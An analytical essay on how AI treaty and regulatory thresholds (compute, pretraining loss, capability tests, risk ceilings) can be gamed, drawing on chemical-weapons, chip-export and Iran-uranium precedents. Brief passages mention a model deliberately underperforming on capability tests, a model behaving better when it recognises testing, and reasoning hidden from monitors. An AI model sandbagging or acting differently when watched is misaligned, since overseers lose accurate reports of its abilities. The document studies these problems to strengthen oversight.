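Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents now known as Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that its members must declare and open to inspection. The schedules did not originally include the Novichoks, even though Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Novichok programme, had revealed the programme in 1992.

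The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical, whether or not its schedules list it, unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The absence of Novichoks from the schedules therefore wasn't a loophole. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain accused the Russian state, which denied involvement, but the two governments didn't have to argue about whether an unlisted poison could be a chemical weapon. Chlorine, which was used in the Syrian attacks, isn't on the schedules either.

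The omission still made violations harder to detect. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest list, and must declare the facilities that make them. A laboratory producing a few grams of an unlisted agent could break the general ban yet escape these routine checks.

In November 2019, 20 months after the Salisbury attack, the convention's members agreed to add groups of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first change they had ever made to the schedules. It took effect in June 2020. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and the convention's inspectors found a nerve agent that resembled two of the new entries but was not on the list.

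### Why self-improvement is hard to define

A general ban of this kind would be harder to write into an AI treaty, because there is no agreed equivalent of "toxic". Field and colleagues asked the researchers they interviewed about red lines on automated AI research, described as limits that should trigger a big response by developers or governments. The researchers disagreed on whether such lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties.

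A forecasting researcher told the interviewers that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger behind it. A test score is a concrete red line, but a model can pass the test without being able to improve itself. A red line at "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but few people would agree on when it had begun. Another participant pointed out that even a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, does some optimisation. Read broadly, a ban would cover tools that programmers have used for decades.

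They also worried that a red line set too early might block useful work and that one set too late would be useless. A former researcher at a frontier company nevertheless called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule leaves an interested party less room to argue that its case is different.

Field and colleagues interviewed these people in August and September 2025, after inviting 182. The sample wasn't random, so we can't infer how common each view is from the division of opinion, but the definitional problem doesn't depend on how many people mentioned it. Almost all the participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Such reports could also help with definitions, because outsiders would see how a company interprets a term before a dispute starts.

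Critics have made a similar objection to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, saying that its examples are not clear lines. The examples include systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing "meaningful" human control. The organisers reply that these are illustrations, and that governments and experts should settle the exact limits. This is reasonable for a campaign, since signatories who agree on the need for red lines may disagree about each one. But loopholes appear when the exact limits are set, and the campaign leaves that work to governments.

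### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. For that level, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, as a requirement for large-scale internal deployment. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI concedes that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on those safeguards.

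OpenAI argued that the requirement didn't apply. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to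 him.

Both sides can cite the framework. The column listing the safeguards has no condition about autonomy, which favours the critics. The column beside it, which describes the risk, says that a model able to bypass OpenAI's internal controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which favours OpenAI. The critics' reading seems more natural, but there was some doubt about it even before the dispute. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, ten months before the release, Zach Stein-Perlman summarised High cyber capability as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

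Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admits that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies. It treated the model as High on cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, its narrower reading might have made no difference.

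SB 53 forbids a large developer from making materially misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a sincere misreading could still be a violation. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

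OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and could rewrite it. In May 2026 it published a separate document for its legal obligations and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Fewer of the framework's promises may be enforceable as a result, though a court could disagree. By August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). None of this shows that OpenAI planned the ambiguity. A treaty that let each developer define its own red lines would create the same problem even if every company were honest.

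### Precise rules and broad standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains the underlying trade-off in his 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers set the limit in advance, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides what counts as excessive after someone has driven. A rule takes lawmakers more effort to write than a standard, but takes drivers and courts less effort to apply.

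Kaplow's main conclusion is that rules make more sense for conduct that happens often. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. With *n* cases, the rule is cheaper if 100 + *n* < 20 + 5*n*, which is true when there are more than 20 cases. Few companies train frontier models, and each model differs from the last, so a standard would often be cheaper.

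AI complicates the choice between precise rules and broad standards. Courts decide what a standard requires only after someone has acted, which is too late if the act is a catastrophe. But a precise rule can be gamed, because a company with good lawyers can study it and find the gap before any inspector does. Under a standard, that company can't be sure a clever reading will survive review. However, an honest company can't be sure what is allowed either, and a powerful state may insist on the reading it prefers.

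Kaplow points out that precision and simplicity are separate choices. Drafters can add many conditions to a precise rule so that it fits its purpose more closely, but each condition adds another term to argue over. They can also replace the disputed words with a measured quantity, but parties can then game the measurement instead of the definition.

### Remedies for loopholes

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad standard with precise lists, and an AI treaty could do the same. A general ban would cover systems that nobody had thought to name, and inspectors would routinely check for the capabilities or research practices on a list. The treaty would need an explicit provision that anything missing from the list can still be illegal, because otherwise a developer would treat the list as complete.

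Defining the ban by purpose would work better for some dangers than for others. A model that designs proteins could serve medicine or weapons, so it makes sense to ask what its operator intends and whether the scale of the work fits the stated aim. Purpose is a weaker test for self-improvement, because a company that only wants better medicines could still lose control of a system that rewrites itself. The drafters would do better to define the result they want to prevent in that case, such as AI systems producing a more capable successor without effective human review. "Effective" is another word of degree, so they would also have to specify what reviewers must see and what they must have the power to stop.

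An amendable list stays current only if someone has the power to amend it. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement doesn't cover "deploy" or "critical safety incident", and the incident definition was the one that mattered after the attack on Hugging Face. The legislature can still change that definition, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An international treaty would be slower to change if every member had to agree. It could instead let a technical body add items by a qualified majority, but states might refuse to join if others could extend their obligations without their consent.

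The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already offers some protection against strained readings. Article 31 requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms, in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. Under that rule, a government would struggle to argue that a model with one altered weight is not a "copy".

This helps less when the purpose is in dispute. The preamble to the whaling convention refers to both conserving whales and developing the whaling industry, so the Court refused to read the research exemption either broadly or narrowly. An AI treaty that promised both safety and wide access to AI's benefits would risk the same result unless its drafters specified which aim prevails when the two conflict.

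Good-faith interpretation also needs a judge whom the parties accept. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given its own. So the treaty would have to name its own court or panel, and preferably let developers ask for a ruling before they act. Tax authorities in many countries already issue such rulings. Each ruling turns part of a vague standard into a precise rule, but it also shows the next developer exactly where the line is.

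## Keeping a model just below a measured threshold

Once drafters replace disputed words with a number, a developer knows the exact limit. Obligations usually increase sharply at that threshold, so a small reduction in the measured quantity can save the developer a lot of money. In a hypothetical example, any model above a compute threshold needs tests costing $10 million, and each extra 1% of training compute is worth $1 million to the developer. A company that planned to exceed the threshold by 5% loses $5 million in value by cutting back, but saves $10 million in testing. In general, a company cuts back if *V*(*x*) − *V*(*T*) < *B*, where *x* is the compute it planned to use, *T* is the threshold, *V* is the value of the resulting model and *B* is the cost of the obligations. With these figures, every company that planned to exceed the threshold by less than 10% stops just below it. Statisticians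 can sometimes detect the resulting cluster of models.

If the threshold marks a ban, every law-abiding company that wanted to go further will stop just below it. A model at 99% of a compute cap is therefore no more suspicious than a car travelling just under the speed limit. It is about as dangerous as a model at 101%, but any threshold has this drawback. Stopping just below the cap is gaming only if the developer makes up for the compute it gave up in a way the cap doesn't measure.

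### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to a chip only if it reached both a limit on arithmetic performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The data-exchange limit made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

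Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. By November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second but did arithmetic as fast as the A100. It later made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to compensate for the slower connections.

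Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test. The chip would have been an honest adaptation if officials had only wanted slower connections, but in October 2023 they made it clear that they had wanted more. They dropped the data-exchange limit, so a chip with the A800's arithmetic performance now needed a licence whatever its connection speed. They also added limits on performance relative to a chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips.

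Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the government's measure of performance, just under a limit of 2,400. The H20 is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but moves data to and from its memory faster, which helps when running a finished model. The United States imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then agreed to let sales resume that summer.

Detection was easy because anyone could read the specifications. But the government took a year to close the first gap, and Chinese companies bought chips in the meantime.

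### Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium

In September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20% enriched uranium to make one bomb once it was enriched further. Israeli officials and outside analysts put that amount at roughly 240 to 250 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into centrifuges.

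That November, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had produced 233 kg in total and held 135 kg. A year later it had produced 410 kg but held only 196 kg, because it had turned most of the new material into an oxide for reactor fuel, which didn't count towards the line.

Iran had a research reactor in Tehran that ran on 20% fuel, so the conversion had a civilian explanation. But it could have turned unused oxide back into hexafluoride, and in the same year it installed thousands more centrifuges, including about a thousand of a faster type. Its capacity to produce a bomb grew while the stock stayed under the line, and by late 2013 American officials thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one in two to three months.

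Israel drew the line alone, Iran never accepted it, and Iran's intentions are uncertain. Even so, the stock was not a good measure of how close Iran was to a bomb, although inspectors measured it to within a kilogram or so.

### Compute thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a treaty based on training compute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with thresholds far lower than those in existing law.

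| Training compute above | Where | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Draft treaty | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| 10²³ operations | Draft treaty | Ban on this much further training of an existing model |
| 10²⁴ operations | Draft treaty | Ban on the training run |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties such as testing and incident reporting |
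| 10²⁶ operations | California and New York laws | Model counts as a frontier model, with safety duties for its developer |

Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous. The ban would forbid training new models on the scale of some already in public use. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

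A separate limit on further training is needed because a developer could otherwise improve an existing model without ever crossing 10²⁴ operations. The EU has a looser rule for modified models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could use another 9 × 10²⁴, almost enough to cross the EU's threshold for a new model, without taking on those duties.

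The draft treaty also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Running at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in two weeks and 10²⁴ in four years. A developer with ten such sites could reach 10²⁴ in about five months, if it could link them efficiently. This would be a violation, but each site would look legal on its own, so inspectors would have to work out which ones belonged together.

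A harder problem for the coalition, as Finke noted, is that algorithms and data keep improving under a cap. If these improvements made compute three times as effective each year, then after two years a training run just under 10²⁴ would match one that took almost 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research that would advance frontier AI. The compute threshold needs these restrictions to remain effective, but they bring back the arguments about definitions that a numerical threshold was supposed to avoid.

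### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

By late 2026, algorithms had already weakened the higher thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that California and New York both use the 10²⁶ threshold to decide which models their safety laws cover.

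This is evidence that compute is failing as a proxy for capability, not that Anthropic gamed the threshold. Gaming would have meant holding its compute down to escape the laws, or moving work into something they didn't count, but Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had also been calling since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. An outsider can't rule out that the threshold influenced some models, but nothing in the disclosure requires that explanation. The result for a regulator is much the same either way, because very capable models can fall outside the definition.

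The disclosure caused some alarm among people who work on AI treaties. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the count includes training after the initial stage and calls the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A secret project is easier to hide if it needs less compute.

Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. The draft treaty also has a larger margin than the state laws because it bans training at 10²⁴, a hundredth of their threshold. Kaplan's disclosure shows that 10²⁶ is too high to cover many leading models, but it doesn't show how capable a model trained with 10²⁴ would be.

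Kaplan goes further. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single training run, even without limiting the speed of its research. It would still need a lot of compute to run experiments and generate training data. A threshold that counted only the final run would miss this compute, which may produce much of the progress.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

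Kaplan was answering a proposal to replace compute with a measure closer to capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss. He published OpenAI's own figures to start the discussion.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its pretraining loss is the average of these losses across the text. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69, so a better model has a lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which expresses the same thing on another scale.

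The loss falls when a developer uses more compute or better algorithms, so a limit on it would catch algorithmic progress that a compute threshold misses. Developers can also measure the loss before they begin the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. The company's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156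 a year since February, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, though a few months of data are a weak basis for a forecast.

This would be a voluntary standard among companies, but a treaty could adopt the same measure. Developers subject to it would want their models' loss to look higher than it is, because a high loss keeps a model away from the limit.

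A developer could keep a model just below the threshold through its choice of tokens. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60. If one divides the passage into 60 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this difference was not hard. They seem right about the adjustment, because inspectors could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

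The choice of text is harder to standardise. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists differences in data sets and training methods among the obstacles to comparing companies. OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own code, and Anthropic uses different data, so their published figures aren't comparable. A treaty body would need to use the same confidential set of texts for every developer, and no model could have been trained on it. Developers would at least have little reason to train on it secretly, since this would lower their loss and bring them nearer the limit.

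Inspectors could still get a misleading result from a standard test. Kaplan argues that a developer can worsen a model's loss through choices late in pretraining, with almost no harm to the finished product, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad index of capabilities would mean selling a weaker product or lying about it. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar objection on LessWrong. Manheim thought that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game, though he agreed that deliberately worsening the loss on a particular data set would be trivial. These are informed judgements, since no developer has yet faced a limit on loss.

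There is much better evidence that a developer can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's post for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI had no limit to evade when it built o3, so loss is another weak proxy here, but a company that wanted to evade a limit could take the same route. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats Kaplan's warning that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the waiting time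 to find better training methods. A company could also move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, which would lead to disputes with inspectors about where pretraining ends.

Kaplan thinks this shift could make models more dangerous as well as harder to measure. Heavy reinforcement learning can magnify any mistake in how the developer rewards a model, and Anthropic runs thousands of separate training tasks, each with its own rewards. In the company's automated tests of four recent models, scores for bad behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. But Fable was the most likely to recognise it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

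OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that stronger pretrained models will do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this is a real drawback. Both companies also have a commercial interest in which measure becomes the standard, but the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are hard to dismiss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still values the measure for forecasting how strong a model will be. Anthropic would keep it as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model.

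### Passing a capability test by chance

A test of the finished model reflects any gains from reinforcement learning. But the result depends on how many times inspectors run the test and how much effort they allow the model.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for hacking ability, based on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of completing all 32 steps was distinguishable from zero. Every attempt would have the same limit of 100 million tokens and use the same supporting software, and the testers would fix the number of attempts in advance. The paper also estimates expected harm, but the threshold doesn't depend on that estimate.

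No model released before 2026 completed the whole attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two out of ten and Claude Mythos Preview in six. Anterola and colleagues argue that the point where models go from no successes to some is a natural place for a threshold, because a figure such as 5% would be harder to defend.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 5%. It has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing ten attempts in a row and appearing to lack the ability being tested. With 60 attempts, the chance of failing them all drops to 5%. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold would therefore prefer a short test. If it could run three sets of ten and report whichever it liked, it would have a 94% chance of getting at least one set with no successes. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents this only if somebody checks that the developer didn't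 run extra attempts.

Anterola and colleagues apply the threshold to the lower end of a confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with the result, to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome. A model crosses the threshold when that lower end is above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson method they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. A model therefore crosses the threshold if it succeeds even once, which is a defensible precaution but makes the number of attempts even more important.

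Their summary of the evidence also lists Claude Opus 4.6's success probability as below 5%. Ten failures can't establish that, since a model with a 25% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The testers would need at least 59 attempts without a success to support a figure below 5% with 95% confidence.

Test results also depend on the token budget. Performance on this range improved by up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, and a wealthy attacker could pay for them. A developer could therefore pass an honest, well-documented test only because the token budget was too small. A developer might also deliberately make the model underperform, or the model might do so itself, and then even a test with a large budget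 would understate the danger.

### Safety margins, fixed tests and updated thresholds

The parties could place a threshold well below the point where they expect danger to begin. A model deliberately kept just under the threshold would then be relatively safe. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If the threshold is a factor *m* below the danger point and algorithms make compute *g* times more useful each year, the margin lasts ln *m* / ln *g* years. With *g* = 3, a tenfold margin lasts about two years and a hundredfold margin about four.

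This calculation requires knowing where the danger begins, and Scher and colleagues say nobody does. A wide margin also forbids many harmless models, and companies will cite those models when lobbying for a higher threshold. A wide margin is easiest to justify when the harm would be irreversible and the parties can't amend the treaty quickly.

A margin costs less for capability tests. The parties can act on a low success rate and require enough attempts to detect it. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. If a million tokens cost $10, each attempt on the cyber range would cost $1,000 and the full series $300,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

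Fixed conditions make results comparable and stop developers from choosing the most flattering version of a test. The treaty body should therefore set the number of attempts, the token budget and the supporting software before it sees the model. Ideally, it would run the tests itself or place its own staff inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting independent evaluators of this kind, according to 机器之心. But fixed conditions become outdated, because developers learn what a familiar test contains, and a budget of 100 million tokens will fall further behind what an attacker can afford as tokens get cheaper. The parties could fix the procedure while regularly replacing the tasks and raising the budget.

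They would also have to update the threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower its compute limit to compensate for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and would require only a few states to approve a change so that the parties can react quickly. The two countries they put in charge have the most powerful AI companies, so either might resist a change that hurt its own companies. If the limit instead fell automatically each year unless the parties agreed to suspend the reduction, whoever wanted to keep the old limit would have to persuade the others. But the limit might fall too fast if progress slowed.

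A model trained legally under an old threshold would remain in use after the threshold was updated, unless the treaty also covered existing models. If its developer had published the weights, nobody could recall them. Similarly, the American government stopped further sales of the A800 to China in 2023, but the chips already there stayed.

Drafters can also make gaming harder by applying a restriction when a model crosses any one of several limits. Under the 2022 chip rule, a product needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to reduce just one and chose the one that mattered least to its customers. If a treaty restricted any model that crossed a limit on compute, pretraining loss or dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to stay within all three. More harmless models would also cross a limit, so the parties would need a quick way to clear them, and someone would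 have to judge how dangerous each one was.

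## How favourable assumptions bring a risk estimate under a ceiling

Under a risk ceiling, a developer may proceed only if the estimated risk from its model is below a set limit. Any estimate of a rare harm depends on assumptions, and a developer can choose ones that bring the result below the limit.

### Building a risk model

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The modeller repeats this for every kind of attack, subtracts the harm that attackers would have done without the AI model, and adds up the differences. The last step is to scale the total by how widely the developer releases the model, since criminals will get less help from a model restricted to vetted customers than from one that anyone can use. In symbols:

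expected harm = *s* × Σ (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI − *N* × *P* × *h* without AI)

*N* is the number of attempts, *P* the probability of success, *h* the damage per success and *s* the exposure, which equals 1 for ordinary public access. The sum runs over the scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure for building such models. It argues that the capability tests companies rely on measure only the source of a risk, while a model like this one produces an estimate that a regulator can compare with a limit.

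Because the factors multiply, modest changes add up quickly. In a hypothetical example, two analysts assess the same AI model:

| Assumption | Cautious analyst | Favourable analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $20 million | $10 million |
| Share of attackers who get access to the model | 50% | 25% |
| Share of misuse that monitoring misses | 40% | 20% |
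| **Expected harm a year** | **$800 million** | **$25 million** |

The second analyst halved each of five factors, which cuts the result 32-fold (2⁵). If the ceiling is $100 million, the first estimate is eight times the limit and the second is well below it. A reviewer who challenges any single row will find only a twofold difference, which is small for this field. With ten factors, the same habit would cut the result about a thousandfold. Someone who wanted to stop the release could double each factor instead.

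### An estimate of AI-enabled cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues work through an estimate of this kind for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They start with an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of crime and estimate how much the model would add to each. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, to which the model adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of those succeed and each success costs $10,000, the extra harm is $19.2 billion.

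With public access to the model, the ten kinds of crime add up to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from the definitions of catastrophic risk in California and New York law. To meet it, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

Now suppose a developer offers the model only to vetted customers and assumes that this reduces exposure to 5%. The 5% is hypothetical and doesn't come from their paper. The result scales with the baseline:

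| Assumed cybercrime damage without AI | Extra harm at public access | Extra harm at 5% exposure | Under $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $0.68 billion | Yes |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $3.4 billion | No |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $6.8 billion | No |

The developer can therefore go from failing to passing by choosing any baseline below about $147 billion, without changing the model, the customers or the safeguards. The $100 billion figure is at the low end of a published interval, so a critic couldn't dismiss it as invented. A bolder developer could use the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 and pass with exposure as high as 44%, although Anterola and colleagues warn that reported losses are only a lower bound.

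They call all their parameter values, including those for exposure, illustrative and say that nobody should use them for release decisions without independent validation. Their guesses for vetted access imply about 0.5% of the exposure under public access and $0.32 billion in harm. If that exposure estimate is too low by a little more than a factor of three, vetted access fails as well.

Public access is harder to bring under the $1 billion ceiling, because even the lowest baseline in the interval gives a total of $13.6 billion. A developer would need to combine that baseline with other favourable assumptions. If it assumed that defenders using AI would prevent all the extra high-volume crime, such as phishing and simple malware, $3.65 billion would remain. It could then lower the success rate for skilled break-ins. Anterola and colleagues use 60%, because Mythos Preview completed six of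 ten simulated attacks, but multiplying their estimates for each stage of an attack gives only 8.4%. They acknowledge this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% brings the total to $0.55 billion, which is below the ceiling.

However, the assumption about defenders is extreme. If defenders prevented 75% of the extra high-volume crime, the largest partial reduction Anterola and colleagues test, the total would be about $3 billion. Shading an estimate therefore has limits, and it works best when an honest estimate would be close to the ceiling, because the developer then needs only one or two assumptions that a reasonable person might make anyway.

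The calculation also counts only additional attacks, an assumption that lowers the result and is easier to miss. If existing criminals also used the model, and their success rates rose to those of the additional attacks wherever those were higher, the total would increase by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion.

### Leaving out scenarios and subtracting benefits

A scenario that the modeller leaves out adds nothing to the estimate of total risk. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that many current methods may therefore produce only lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company compare two safeguards, but it can't show that the total risk is below a ceiling. There is no objective test of whether a list of scenarios is long enough.

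Anterola and colleagues produced a figure for cybercrime but not for biological attacks, because they found the evidence too thin. If a treaty let developers add up only the risks they could quantify, a developer would benefit from knowing less about the risk of biological attacks. The parties would have to assign a default value to risks that nobody has managed to estimate, and set it high enough to give developers a reason to replace it with evidence.

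A modeller can also leave out routes within a scenario. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to complete a necessary step, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A model that includes only one of them gives 10%, and a reader can't detect the omission from the final figure.

An AI model that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them, but Anterola and colleagues set this benefit to zero and describe their total as gross harm. That makes their estimate too high, perhaps by a lot. If AI prevented 14% of the original $500 billion in damage, the savings would offset all the extra harm. A developer could then satisfy any ceiling on *net* cyber harm, even with a model that made a rare attack on a power grid more likely. The savings would be real but would come mainly from preventing ordinary fraud. A treaty meant to prevent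 catastrophes would need to count those savings separately from catastrophic risk.

### Risk compared with what?

Most estimates of AI risk are marginal, meaning that they measure the increase in risk over a baseline. This is often sensible, because it isolates what the new model changes. But analysts can choose from many baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

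Companies don't agree on which baseline to use, and one company may use several. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a footnote in which Google DeepMind says that it measures a model's help with misuse against a world without generative AI. Yet Williams and colleagues point out that the company's framework also allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker protection. Unlike the first baseline, which is fixed, this one moves whenever another company releases a model.

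The competitor baseline gives developers the most room to lower a risk estimate. As of October 2025, at least six companies referred to it in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The argument for it is that if a dangerous model is already available, strict safeguards on a second one cost money and protect nobody. OpenAI said it would relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer had released such a model without comparable safeguards, and only if relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

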